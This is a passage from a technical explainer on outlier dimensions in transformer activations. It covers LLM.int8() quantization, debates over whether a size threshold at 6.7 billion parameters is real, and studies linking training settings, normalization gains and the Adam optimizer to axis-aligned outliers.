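In symbols, with bars for stored integers and $\Delta$ for step sizes,

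$$Y_{tj} \approx \sum_{k\in O} X_{tk}W_{kj} \;+\; \Delta^{X}_{t}\,\Delta^{W}_{j}\sum_{k\notin O}\bar X_{tk}\,\bar W_{kj}.$$

The paper calls steps 3 and 4 "vector-wise quantization" and the split "mixed-precision decomposition". The split adds little overhead because $O$ is small. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, $O$ has at most seven members, so over 99.9% of the values still go through the 8-bit multiplication. Step 1 is less strict than the detection rule, since one large value in the current text is enough to place a column in $O$.

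A diagram in *Accessible Foundation Models* (2024), Dettmers's doctoral thesis, uses numbers small enough to follow by hand. One row of $X$ is (2, 45, −1, −17, −1) and one column of $W$ is (−1, 2, 0, 3, −1), so the exact product is 38. The outliers, 45 and −17, are multiplied in 16 bits and contribute 45 × 2 − 17 × 3 = 39. The remaining entries, (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, −1), are scaled by their largest magnitudes, 2 and 1, to the 8-bit integers (127, −64, −64) and (−127, 0, −127). Their product is −8,001, which rescales to −0.99, so the total is 38.01. If all five entries were multiplied in 8 bits, the step size for the row would be 45/127 and the result would be 38.28. The error would be more than 30 times as large, even though these outliers are mild compared with those in a 13-billion-parameter model.

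### What the method preserved

Dettmers and colleagues compared the methods on the five fairseq models. The table shows perplexity on C4, where lower is better.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, no rounding | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one constant per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Zeropoint, one constant per tensor | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
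| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zeropoint, vector-wise | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax, the 13-billion model has a perplexity of 19.08, which is worse than the 1.3-billion model's under the same method. LLM.int8() lowers the perplexity to 12.45, the same as without rounding. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the split. Vector-wise constants alone lower the perplexity only to 16.48, while the split combined with constants for the rows of $X$, but not for the columns of $W$, lowers it to 12.46.

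The table also complicates the link between the 6.7-billion threshold and the failure of 8-bit methods. Plain absmax quantization raises perplexity most in the smallest model, where it more than triples. At 6.7 billion parameters, where outliers already affect every layer, vector-wise zeropoint quantization raises perplexity only from 13.30 to 13.38. At 13 billion, it raises perplexity by a full point, which Dettmers and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors and larger outliers. Whether an 8-bit method failed therefore depended on the outliers' magnitude and how well the method suited one-sided values, as well as on whether outliers appeared in every layer.

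LLM.int8() matched 16-bit accuracy on OPT models of every size up to 175 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) gives the individual scores for OPT-175B and for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. For both models, the 8-bit and 16-bit versions scored within one percentage point of each other on every accuracy test. BLOOM's weights take up 352 gigabytes in 16 bits, but in 8 bits the model fits on one server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards. The largest OPT model that fits on the same server in 16 bits has 66 billion parameters.

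The method saved memory but could make models slower. Hugging Face found that BLOOM ran 15% to 23% slower with LLM.int8() than in 16 bits, and smaller models slowed down much more. Multiplying in 8 bits saves enough time to offset finding the outliers and splitting and rounding the matrices only when the multiplications are large. In the paper's benchmark of one feed-forward multiplication, LLM.int8() ran at 0.14 times the 16-bit speed in the smallest GPT-3 configuration, 0.86 times at 6.7 billion parameters and 1.81 times at 175 billion.

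The method was also less successful in training than in running finished models. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 8-bit feed-forward layers and got a perplexity of 9.93, about the same as the full-precision model's 9.99. When they also put the attention projections in 8 bits, perplexity rose to 10.52, and keeping 1% of the dimensions in 16 bits lowered it only to 10.41.

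Faster ways of handling outliers followed within months, but LLM.int8() has remained in use. According to Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes* documentation, the library still supports it with a default threshold of 6, but small models and fine-tuning may need a lower one.

### Dettmers's account of what outliers do

The paper measures outliers but doesn't explain their purpose. Dettmers offered an explanation in his blog post, which he described as a more speculative version of the paper that includes results he had found too hard to verify for publication.

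He proposed that a transformer has two processing streams. In one, the model builds features that describe the input. In the other, it removes features that are irrelevant in the current context, and the outlier dimensions serve this second stream. His example starts with a token whose vector is (0, 1, −60, 4), where the third coordinate is the outlier. The next weight matrix produces four outputs. Every weight is −1, except that the weights from the outlier to the first and fourth outputs are +1. The results are

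$$(-65,\; 55,\; 55,\; -65).$$

After a softmax, the first and fourth outputs are almost 0 and the other two are 0.5 each. Changing the sign of one weight is therefore enough to reduce an output to almost 0, and this works for every token as long as the outlier keeps the same sign and dimension. This account would explain why most outliers are one-sided and why they appear in the same few dimensions.

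The example is closer to a feed-forward block than to attention. Many feed-forward blocks set negative numbers to zero, which would directly remove the two outputs at −65. In an attention head, softmax compares the scores of different tokens, not the outputs of one projection, so the outlier would have to affect attention less directly. In the removal test, attention became less concentrated without the outliers, which is compatible with this account but also with others. Dettmers did not report an experiment that tracked particular features and showed outliers removing them.

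Dettmers also described how the outliers spread as models grow. At 125 million parameters, they occur in the attention projections that produce queries, keys and values. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion, they also appear in the attention output and feed-forward layers, but the dimension can vary between layers and between batches of text. Between 2.7 billion and 6 billion, about 60% of layers use the same dimension, and at about 6.7 billion all of them do. He interpreted this as coordination, since a shared dimension would let any layer apply the same removal mechanism. The paper reports similar figures for affected layers, which show that the outliers coincide but not that the layers benefit from this.

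He wrote that several other changes happen quickly after that point. Outlier values grow from about 15 in a 6-billion model to about 60 in a 13-billion one, and then more slowly, to about 95 in OPT-66B. Attention concentrates on a few tokens. Feed-forward layers use more of their weights, so engineers can delete well under 5% of them before performance suffers, compared with about 30% in smaller language models. He also believed that large transformers become more numerically stable, and that engineers could probably run and even train them in fewer than 8 bits if they treated the outliers separately. The paper had suggested that outliers could make 16-bit training less stable. The two views are compatible if only the outliers cause instability and the remaining values are easy to represent, but neither publication tests this.

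### "Two types of transformers"

Dettmers concluded from these observations that there are "two types of transformers", and he warned researchers not to generalize from models below 6.7 billion parameters to models above that size. The warning would affect much more than quantization, because researchers routinely develop methods on small models to save money. Dettmers himself had used a 1.3-billion-parameter baseline at Facebook AI Research, with each training run occupying 128 graphics processors.

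He also suggested that a research group could work around the problem by training models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, measuring how far the outliers have developed in each, and checking whether a new method's performance changes with them. If it does, the group could extrapolate to larger models. This proposal relies on the finding that outliers develop smoothly as perplexity falls, which weakens the idea of two types. If the growth is smooth, the change at 6.7 billion parameters may just be the point where the share of affected layers reaches 100%.

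The evidence for a general dividing line was also thin. Only two of the ten models had outliers in every layer, and both came from the fairseq family. In a second family, OPT, 8-bit accuracy fell in models with 6.7 billion or more parameters, but Meta trained both families, and a drop in accuracy does not show how widely the outliers had spread. Dettmers repeated the 6.7-billion result unchanged in his 2024 thesis, but later tests on other families challenged the role of size. In one, the blogger arb8020 applied a version of the detection rule to Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found outliers in about 30% of layers at every size.

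## 2023 to 2025: does size cause the jump?

Under 8-bit vector-wise quantization, OPT-175B falls to chance accuracy, while BLOOM-176B, which is almost the same size, loses relatively little under a similarly simple 8-bit method. This suggests that size alone does not cause the failure.

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere and its research lab tried to explain this contrast. OPT and BLOOM differ in architecture, training data, hardware and training settings, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The developers of GLM-130B, another large open model, had suggested in 2022 that training settings were responsible. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this idea by training 17 models from scratch, with 410 million to 52 billion parameters.

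### Eleven versions of a 6-billion-parameter model

The team began with 410-million-parameter models, but these lost very little under 8-bit rounding, so they moved to 6 billion parameters. They kept the architecture fixed and varied four settings. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and the optimizer's proposed change $u$, a weight $w$ becomes

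$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta u.$$

Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, here 1. Dropout sets randomly chosen block outputs to zero during training. The fourth setting is the 16-bit number format used for most calculations. bf16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and fp16 uses 5, so fp16 covers a much narrower range and rounds very small numbers to zero.

The table shows how much each version's average score on eight language tests changed when the team rounded weights and activations to 8 bits.

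| Format | Weight decay | Clipping | Dropout | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.1 | no | 0 | −0.09% |
| bf16 | 0.01 | no | 0 | −0.26% |
| bf16 | 0.001 | no | 0 | −1.36% |
| bf16 | 0.001 | yes | 0 | +0.41% |
| bf16 | 0.01 | yes | 0 | +0.77% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0 | +0.32% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | +0.31% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0.4 | −0.27% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0.8 | −0.57% |
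| fp16 | 0.1 | yes | 0 | −0.76% |
| fp16 | 0.01 | yes | 0 | −1.73% |

Without clipping, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the loss from 1.36% to 0.09%. Clipping alone removed the loss at the lowest weight decay, and the three clipped bf16 models without dropout did not benefit from higher weight decay. Both fp16 models did worse than their bf16 counterparts. Ahmadian and colleagues relate this to fp16's tendency to lose very small numbers, though they did not test that explanation. The result fits the original contrast between BLOOM, which was trained in bf16, and OPT, which was trained in fp16.

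Position encoding is a less likely cause. OPT has learned position embeddings, while BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores between distant tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues trained model versions with learned embeddings, fixed sinusoidal ones and ALiBi, and the effects of rounding differed by no more than 0.06%.

The team trained only one model per setting, and most of the differences in the table are small enough to be partly noise. Rounding only adds error, so the 0.77% gain is probably chance, and a chance loss of similar size would be just as likely. In the two worst cases, about half of the loss comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

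The worst of the eleven versions lost 1.73%, whereas OPT-66B lost about 42% on three of the same tests. The experiment therefore shows that training settings can affect quantization, but not that fp16 or low weight decay caused OPT's much larger loss. The team also stopped training at 75,000 steps, when a full run takes more than 200,000, and found that rounding caused larger losses as training went on.

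### The best settings at 52 billion parameters

Ahmadian and colleagues then trained four models fully with the settings they judged best for quantization: bf16, weight decay of 0.1, clipping and no dropout. The table gives average scores on the eight tests. The last column shows a separate experiment in which they rounded only the weights, to 4 bits.

| Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights only |
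|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59.36 | 58.85 | 55.93 |
| 6B | 72.67 | 72.18 | 66.74 |
| 13B | 72.83 | 72.59 | 65.92 |
| 52B | 77.31 | 77.39 | 73.72 |

The paper's introduction reports an 8-bit loss of 0.26% for the 52-billion-parameter model, but its table shows a gain of 0.08 points, which comes from the rounded model getting one more question right on a 100-question test. Either way, the loss is negligible, and it does not grow with size. This model is stronger evidence than the eleven partly trained versions, because a single fully trained model of this size that still works after simple 8-bit rounding shows that size does not make failure inevitable.

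The team also measured the rounding error at the input to the attention projections in one middle layer. It was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model with the same weight decay, and 27.7 times as large in OPT as in the team's own 6-billion model. LayerNorm gains varied twice as much in the fp16 model, which fits the earlier suggestion that gains amplify outliers. But every gain in the similar-sized OPT model is exactly 1, so gains can't amplify outliers there. BLOOM's gains vary five times as much as those in the team's own model, yet BLOOM is fairly robust.

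With help from Dettmers, the team applied the 2022 detection rule, which uses a magnitude threshold of 6. They found no outlier dimensions in any of the 6-billion-parameter versions or the fully trained models. Because this included the versions that lost 1.36% and 1.73% when quantized, the team concluded that the number of outlier dimensions is not always a good proxy for quantization loss.

### A rerun on Qwen3 and mixture-of-experts models

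In 2025, arb8020 repeated the 2022 test on newer models after noticing that models above about 7 billion parameters seemed much more capable than smaller ones. The rerun covered five dense models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and seven mixture-of-experts models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block contains many networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

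arb8020 ran 16 texts of 2,048 tokens through each model and recorded the outputs of the two normalization steps in every layer. The table shows the Qwen3 results. It adds each model's width and a column that divides the reported number of outliers by 16.

| Model | Hidden dimensions | Outliers reported | Outliers ÷ 16 | Mean share of layers | Mean share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 9,212 | 576 | 32.7% | 66.5% |
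| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 16,563 | 1,035 | 30.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1,042 | 65 | 34.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 777 | 49 | 32.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 985 | 62 | 31.4% | 79.0% |

arb8020 concluded from the flat share of layers that there was no phase transition. The share stays flat against perplexity too, which conflicts with the smooth growth that Dettmers and colleagues described. The outliers cover most token positions even in the smallest model, whereas in the 2022 data coverage this wide appeared only at 6.7 billion parameters.

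The flat 30% is weak evidence, however, because arb8020 averaged only over dimensions that had already passed the rule's filter of 25% of layers. The average therefore can't fall below 25%, and a few dimensions that appear in every layer raise it only slightly when many others are near the cutoff. Suppose a model has 65 outlier dimensions, of which 6 appear in every layer and 59 in exactly 25% of layers. The average is then about 32%, close to the reported value, even though the model has as many fully shared outliers as the 6.7-billion-parameter model of 2022.

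The outlier counts are also hard to interpret. Two of the Qwen3 models and one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral-8x7B, have more reported outliers than hidden dimensions, so they can't be counts of distinct dimensions. arb8020 does not define them. They may be sums over texts, since the method in arb8020's earlier post, *outlier features moe*, processes the 16 texts one at a time. Even after dividing by 16, about half of all dimensions in the two smallest models would be outliers, compared with about 1% to 3% in the larger ones. The rerun may therefore contain a sharp drop in outliers between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the opposite of the sharp rise that Dettmers and colleagues reported.

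Across the mixture-of-experts models, the mean share of layers ranges from 29.5% to 63.3%, with no clear relationship to total parameters or to the number active for each token. In the earlier post, which covered only three of these models, the share seemed to rise with active parameters, from 28% to 67%, but the trend disappeared when arb8020 added four more. The two gpt-oss models are the closest to a controlled comparison, and the share falls from 38.1% in the 21-billion-parameter version to 33.1% in the 117-billion-parameter version.

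arb8020 suspected that routing had taken over a job that outliers do in dense models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It identifies a small number of experts as the main source of extreme activations in such models and reports that removing them makes the attention sinks collapse. In these models, extreme values still seem to matter, but a few experts produce them.

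The rerun is one person's exploratory work on one dense model family, as arb8020 acknowledges. Applying the same thresholds to newer models does not necessarily reproduce the 2022 pattern, but layers in the Qwen3 models may still share outliers.

### How a threshold can turn a slope into a jump

A fixed threshold can make gradual growth look sudden. Take a single hidden dimension with a typical magnitude $m$, and suppose that its magnitude varies evenly across layers between $0.8m$ and $1.2m$. The share of layers in which it reaches 6 is

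$$s(m)=\frac{1.2m-6}{0.4m},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Now suppose that $m$ grows by 20% each time the model doubles in size.

| Parameters | Typical magnitude | Range across layers | Share of layers at 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.2 | 3.3 to 5.0 | 0% |
| 2B | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 0% |
| 4B | 6.0 | 4.8 to 7.2 | 50% |
| 8B | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.6 | 92% |
| 16B | 8.6 | 6.9 to 10.4 | 100% |

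In this invented family, the share rises from 0% to 92% between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, even though nothing changes suddenly. It then levels off because it can't exceed 100%, which makes the larger models look as if they have reached a new state. The rise is steeper when the layers are more similar. The 25% filter also adds a step, because a dimension that reaches 6 in 24% of layers isn't counted.

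Something similar may have happened in the fairseq family. The median magnitude of its most common outlier rose by a factor of 2.5 between 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. If every value in that dimension grew by the same factor, the count would change as if the threshold had dropped from 6 to 2.4, a magnitude that even ordinary dimensions sometimes reach. The share of affected layers could then rise from 52% to 100% without any new coordination between layers.

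The threshold can't explain the growth in magnitude, which begins in this family only after 2.7 billion parameters. The change between those two models could be due to size or to some other difference between their training runs.

A magnitude of 6 is also more extreme in some models than in others. LayerNorm converts each coordinate to standard deviations from the token's mean, then multiplies it by a gain. With a gain of 1, as in OPT, a coordinate must be six standard deviations from the mean to reach 6, and with a gain of 0.5 it must be twelve. Differences in gain may partly explain why the same rule flagged nothing in the Cohere models and perhaps half of all dimensions in the smallest Qwen3 models.

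Kurtosis avoids both problems because it has no cutoff and stays the same when every value doubles. For values $x$ with a mean of zero, it is the average of $x^4$ divided by the square of the average of $x^2$. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* uses a version of this measure and finds that the choice of architecture and optimizer affects how strongly outliers develop.

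### Three claims about size

The idea of a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters combines three claims: only large models have outliers, layers suddenly start sharing them as models grow, and simple 8-bit quantization must then fail.

Studies of BERT and Dettmers's own results had already shown that small models have outliers. Anthropic also found them in a model with about 200 million parameters. When Ahmadian and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one set four standard deviations above each token's mean, they counted 55 outlier dimensions in their fully trained 410-million-parameter model and 7 in their 6-billion-parameter model. Researchers later trained a 7-billion-parameter model with low kurtosis, so large models don't always have strong outliers.

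The evidence that layers suddenly start to share outliers as models grow is poor. The jump in the 2022 data falls between models from two families, and Dettmers and colleagues thought growth was gradual when measured against perplexity. Sharing also varied among Cohere models of the same size. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the magnitude threshold to 4.2, the 6-billion-parameter fp16 version with a weight decay of 0.01 had six outlier dimensions, which covered 65.5% of layers and 68.4% of token positions. The number of dimensions and share of layers were about the same as in GPT-J. The other 6-billion-parameter versions differed only in their training settings and had no outlier dimensions. The fixed threshold may exaggerate this contrast too.

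*Basic facts about language model internals*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that even the smallest GPT-2 has outlier dimensions that stay the same from block to block and from text to text. The consistency between blocks is partly expected, because large values persist in the raw residual stream. Dettmers and colleagues mostly measured normalized values, which can cross the threshold in one layer and not in the next. In some model families, outlier dimensions may well be shared across more layers as size increases, but nobody has shown that size alone causes this or that the change is abrupt.

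BLOOM-176B and the 52-billion-parameter Cohere model both survive simple 8-bit rounding, so quantization does not have to fail above a certain size. OPT did fail, but its failure reflects how Meta trained the models and which rounding method engineers used, as well as the models' size. BLOOM also does worse when engineers round its weights alone to 4 bits. The 176-billion-parameter version then loses 29.5% on LAMBADA, and the 7-billion-parameter version loses 18.7%.

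Researchers have similarly claimed that models become harder to quantize as they train on more text. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping tested this on saved checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. They rounded the weights to 3 or 4 bits. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the rounding error stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate at the end of training.

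To separate the two causes, they trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate at different points between about 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The final rounding error was similar each time, despite the difference in data. Higher learning rates reduced the error, in some cases without making the unrounded model worse. Higher weight decay also reduced it, which agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues, but had a smaller effect. The tests rounded only the weights, so they don't show whether the learning rate also affects outliers in the activations.

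## Why the extremes lie along single coordinates, 2023 to 2026

Training settings affect how large a model's outliers grow, but they don't explain why each outlier falls on a single hidden dimension. The design of a transformer doesn't seem to require this, since a model could store a large feature along any direction in the residual stream, and almost every direction mixes thousands of coordinates.

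### A rotation that changes nothing

Write one token's residual stream as a row vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, and let $R$ be a $d \times d$ rotation matrix, so that $RR^{\top}$ is the identity. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes how to rotate a whole network without changing its output. Multiply the embedding table by $R$, so that the stream starts as $hR$ instead of $h$. Then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^{\top}$ on the left, and every matrix that writes to it by $R$ on the right. Each block receives the same numbers as before, and its output $fW_{\text{out}}$ arrives already rotated:

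$$(hR)(R^{\top}W_{\text{in}}) = hW_{\text{in}}, \qquad hR + fW_{\text{out}}R = (h + fW_{\text{out}})R.$$

The final matrix also takes its input from the stream, so it undoes the rotation in the same way. RMSNorm does not interfere, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length and the next matrix can absorb RMSNorm's gains before the rotation is applied.

If nothing favours one of these equivalent networks, training should arrive at an arbitrary one, with its large features along arbitrary directions. A random direction puts roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a feature's magnitude on each coordinate. At width 4,096, a feature of magnitude 60 would put about 60/64 ≈ 0.94 on each coordinate, and the largest share would be only about 3.5. A detection rule with a threshold of 6 would miss the feature, and it would barely increase the error from 8-bit rounding. This is why engineers later rotated models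 before quantizing them.

Real models often concentrate variance in far fewer coordinates than a random basis would. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, coordinate 2276 alone accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward, whereas in a random basis each of the 4,096 coordinates would account for about 0.02%. Attention sinks contribute much of this. The first token makes up 1.2% of the positions but accounts for 56% of the squared magnitude in coordinate 2276 and one other large coordinate. Gemma-4-12B has no comparable coordinate, and the variance along its strongest direction is never more than 3.6 times that along its second strongest.

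The symmetry argument is consistent with a model having one enormous feature, but it gives no reason for that feature to lie along coordinate 2276.

### Kurtosis as a test

Anthropic proposed kurtosis as a test for this alignment. The test treats the $d$ coordinates of one token's vector as $d$ samples from a distribution and measures how heavy its tails are.

The baseline kurtosis of 3 assumes that every feature lies along a random direction. The standard way to generate a random direction is to draw $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the vector to the desired length, so each feature contributes Gaussian-looking values to the coordinates. The token's vector is the sum of these contributions. A sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

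Suppose 4,095 coordinates of a vector hold Gaussian values with variance 1 and the last one holds 60. The average fourth power is about 3,167 and the average square is 1.88, so the kurtosis is $3{,}167/1.88^2 \approx 900$. After a random rotation, the same vector has a kurtosis of about 3.

Kurtosis well above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove the opposite, since the features might have Gaussian values. The highest possible kurtosis is about $d$, the model's width, and occurs when only one coordinate is nonzero, so the same kurtosis means different things in a narrow model and a wide one.

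### Anthropic's experiments at 200 million parameters

Anthropic's team trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden dimensions, then ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 dimensions in which at least one value exceeded 6 in magnitude. Dettmers and colleagues used a much stricter rule, which a single large value does not satisfy, so the two counts are not comparable. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the team applied a random rotation to the same recorded vectors.

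Outliers don't need LayerNorm, although it had seemed the obvious cause, as it had in the studies of BERT. The team replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector and therefore works the same in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the original, and its tails were at least as heavy.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another possible cause, rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one loses the small number's last digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in coordinates of their own. To test this, the team rotated all the matrices of the trained RMSNorm model as described above. The average loss rose slightly from about 3.02, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds, so a finished model can run in any basis.

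Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary widely in size. The team therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the first, every block reads and writes through the same rotation, so the blocks work in one basis while the stream carries information in another. In the second, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two blocks share a basis.

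| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis at the input to the feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the model without rotation |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Both models matched the baseline's loss after about the first billion tokens. If rounding had required separate coordinates, forcing the blocks to work in unrelated bases should have made the model worse. The outliers appeared only when many blocks' weights used the same basis, and they appeared in that basis.

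Alignment with the axes thus looks like an unnecessary side effect of training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar result for 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Oskin inserted a fixed rotation partway through the residual stream, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality.

After these tests, the Adam optimizer was the strongest remaining influence that treats coordinates individually. Anthropic's team blamed it only tentatively, because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model with a different optimizer. They also allowed for another, unidentified mechanism.

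### How Adam depends on coordinates

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient $g$. Adam keeps two running averages for every individual weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad u = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $u$ is the proposed change. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes the steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones.

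The direction of Adam's update depends on the choice of coordinates, as an example with two weights shows. If the first gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step has the direction (1, 1), because each entry is divided by its own magnitude. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step is again (1, 1). In the original coordinates, this second step is (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. SGD moves along (3, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

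*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* explains that if two networks differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and train on the same data in the same order, SGD keeps their outputs identical at every step and Adam does not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces this to Adam's squaring step, since squaring the entries of a rotated vector gives a different result from rotating the squared entries. Only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves Adam unaffected. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also depend on the basis, while gradient descent (with or without momentum), the newer optimizer Muon, and a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights do not.

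Singh demonstrated the effect with a related symmetry inside attention heads, where only the product of the query and key matrices affects the scores. Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated queries and keys. Under Adam, the two models in a pair diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as two models that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%.

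Adam's sensitivity to the basis allows the coordinates to develop differently, but doesn't explain why a few become so large. Equal steps alone would not favour single coordinates, because if every coordinate moves by $\eta$, a vector can grow by $\eta\sqrt{d}$ along a diagonal but only by $\eta$ along an axis. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, observed that the largest weights in their models connect to the outlier dimensions, and inferred that Adam had given these weights unusually large updates. How training selects those weights is still unknown.

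Adam's performance also depends on the coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space, although some structured rotations do no harm or even help. This is compatible with Anthropic's rotated models performing as well as unrotated ones, because Anthropic rotated the vectors that pass between blocks, while Adam still updated the weights in their usual coordinates.

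### Training with SGD and OrthoAdam

The comparison missing from Anthropic's work supports the view that Adam causes the extremes to lie along single coordinates. In a 12-million-parameter language model for simple children's stories, training with Adam pushed the kurtosis above 100, while training with SGD and momentum left it at about 3. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same loss, so the difference does not come from SGD learning less.

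Kaul and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and added an optimizer of their own, OrthoAdam. It assigns each group of weights a fixed random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and changes Adam in three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient, $\bar g = Qg$.
2. Update both running averages and compute Adam's step $\bar u$ from $\bar g$.
3. Rotate the step back, $u = Q^{\top}\bar u$, and apply it to the weights.

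The weights stay in their own coordinates, but Adam squares and divides in an unrelated basis. Some of the models also use softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. Kurtosis in the table is averaged over layers.

| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | ordinary | 26.9 | 263.7 |
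| Adam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 244.7 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain per dimension | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
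| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per dimension | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 |

Kaul and colleagues reached a lower perplexity using SGD with momentum than using Adam, but only because they trained the SGD models eight times as long. OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. This result is hard to reconcile with Maes and colleagues' finding that random rotations make Adam worse.

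The last three rows show that Adam's coordinates are not the only possible cause, because separate gains bring high kurtosis back even under OrthoAdam. A model with a single gain can compute everything that a model with separate gains can, but training adjusts each separate gain individually, which singles out coordinates again. Anthropic had shown that outliers can develop without LayerNorm or separate gains. The OrthoAdam runs suggest that they can also develop without Adam's usual coordinates, as long as the normalization has separate gains.

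Ordinary softmax seems to matter mainly for the first token. In longer runs with a single gain, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately from the rest.

| Model (130M) | Changes | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | both | 10.1 | 7.3 |
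| Llama 2 | none | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 | both | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam removes most of the outliers at ordinary tokens, while softmax-1 acts on the first token. Kaul and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions and heavy attention to the first token have separate causes. The Llama-style model does not fit this pattern, because OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing and only combining it with softmax-1 worked.

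The first token is also hard to explain by the optimizer alone. A kurtosis of 446 is more than half the maximum for a vector of 768 coordinates, so in many layers the first token's vector still lies largely along one axis. If Adam's per-coordinate updates were the whole cause, OrthoAdam's random bases should have prevented this.

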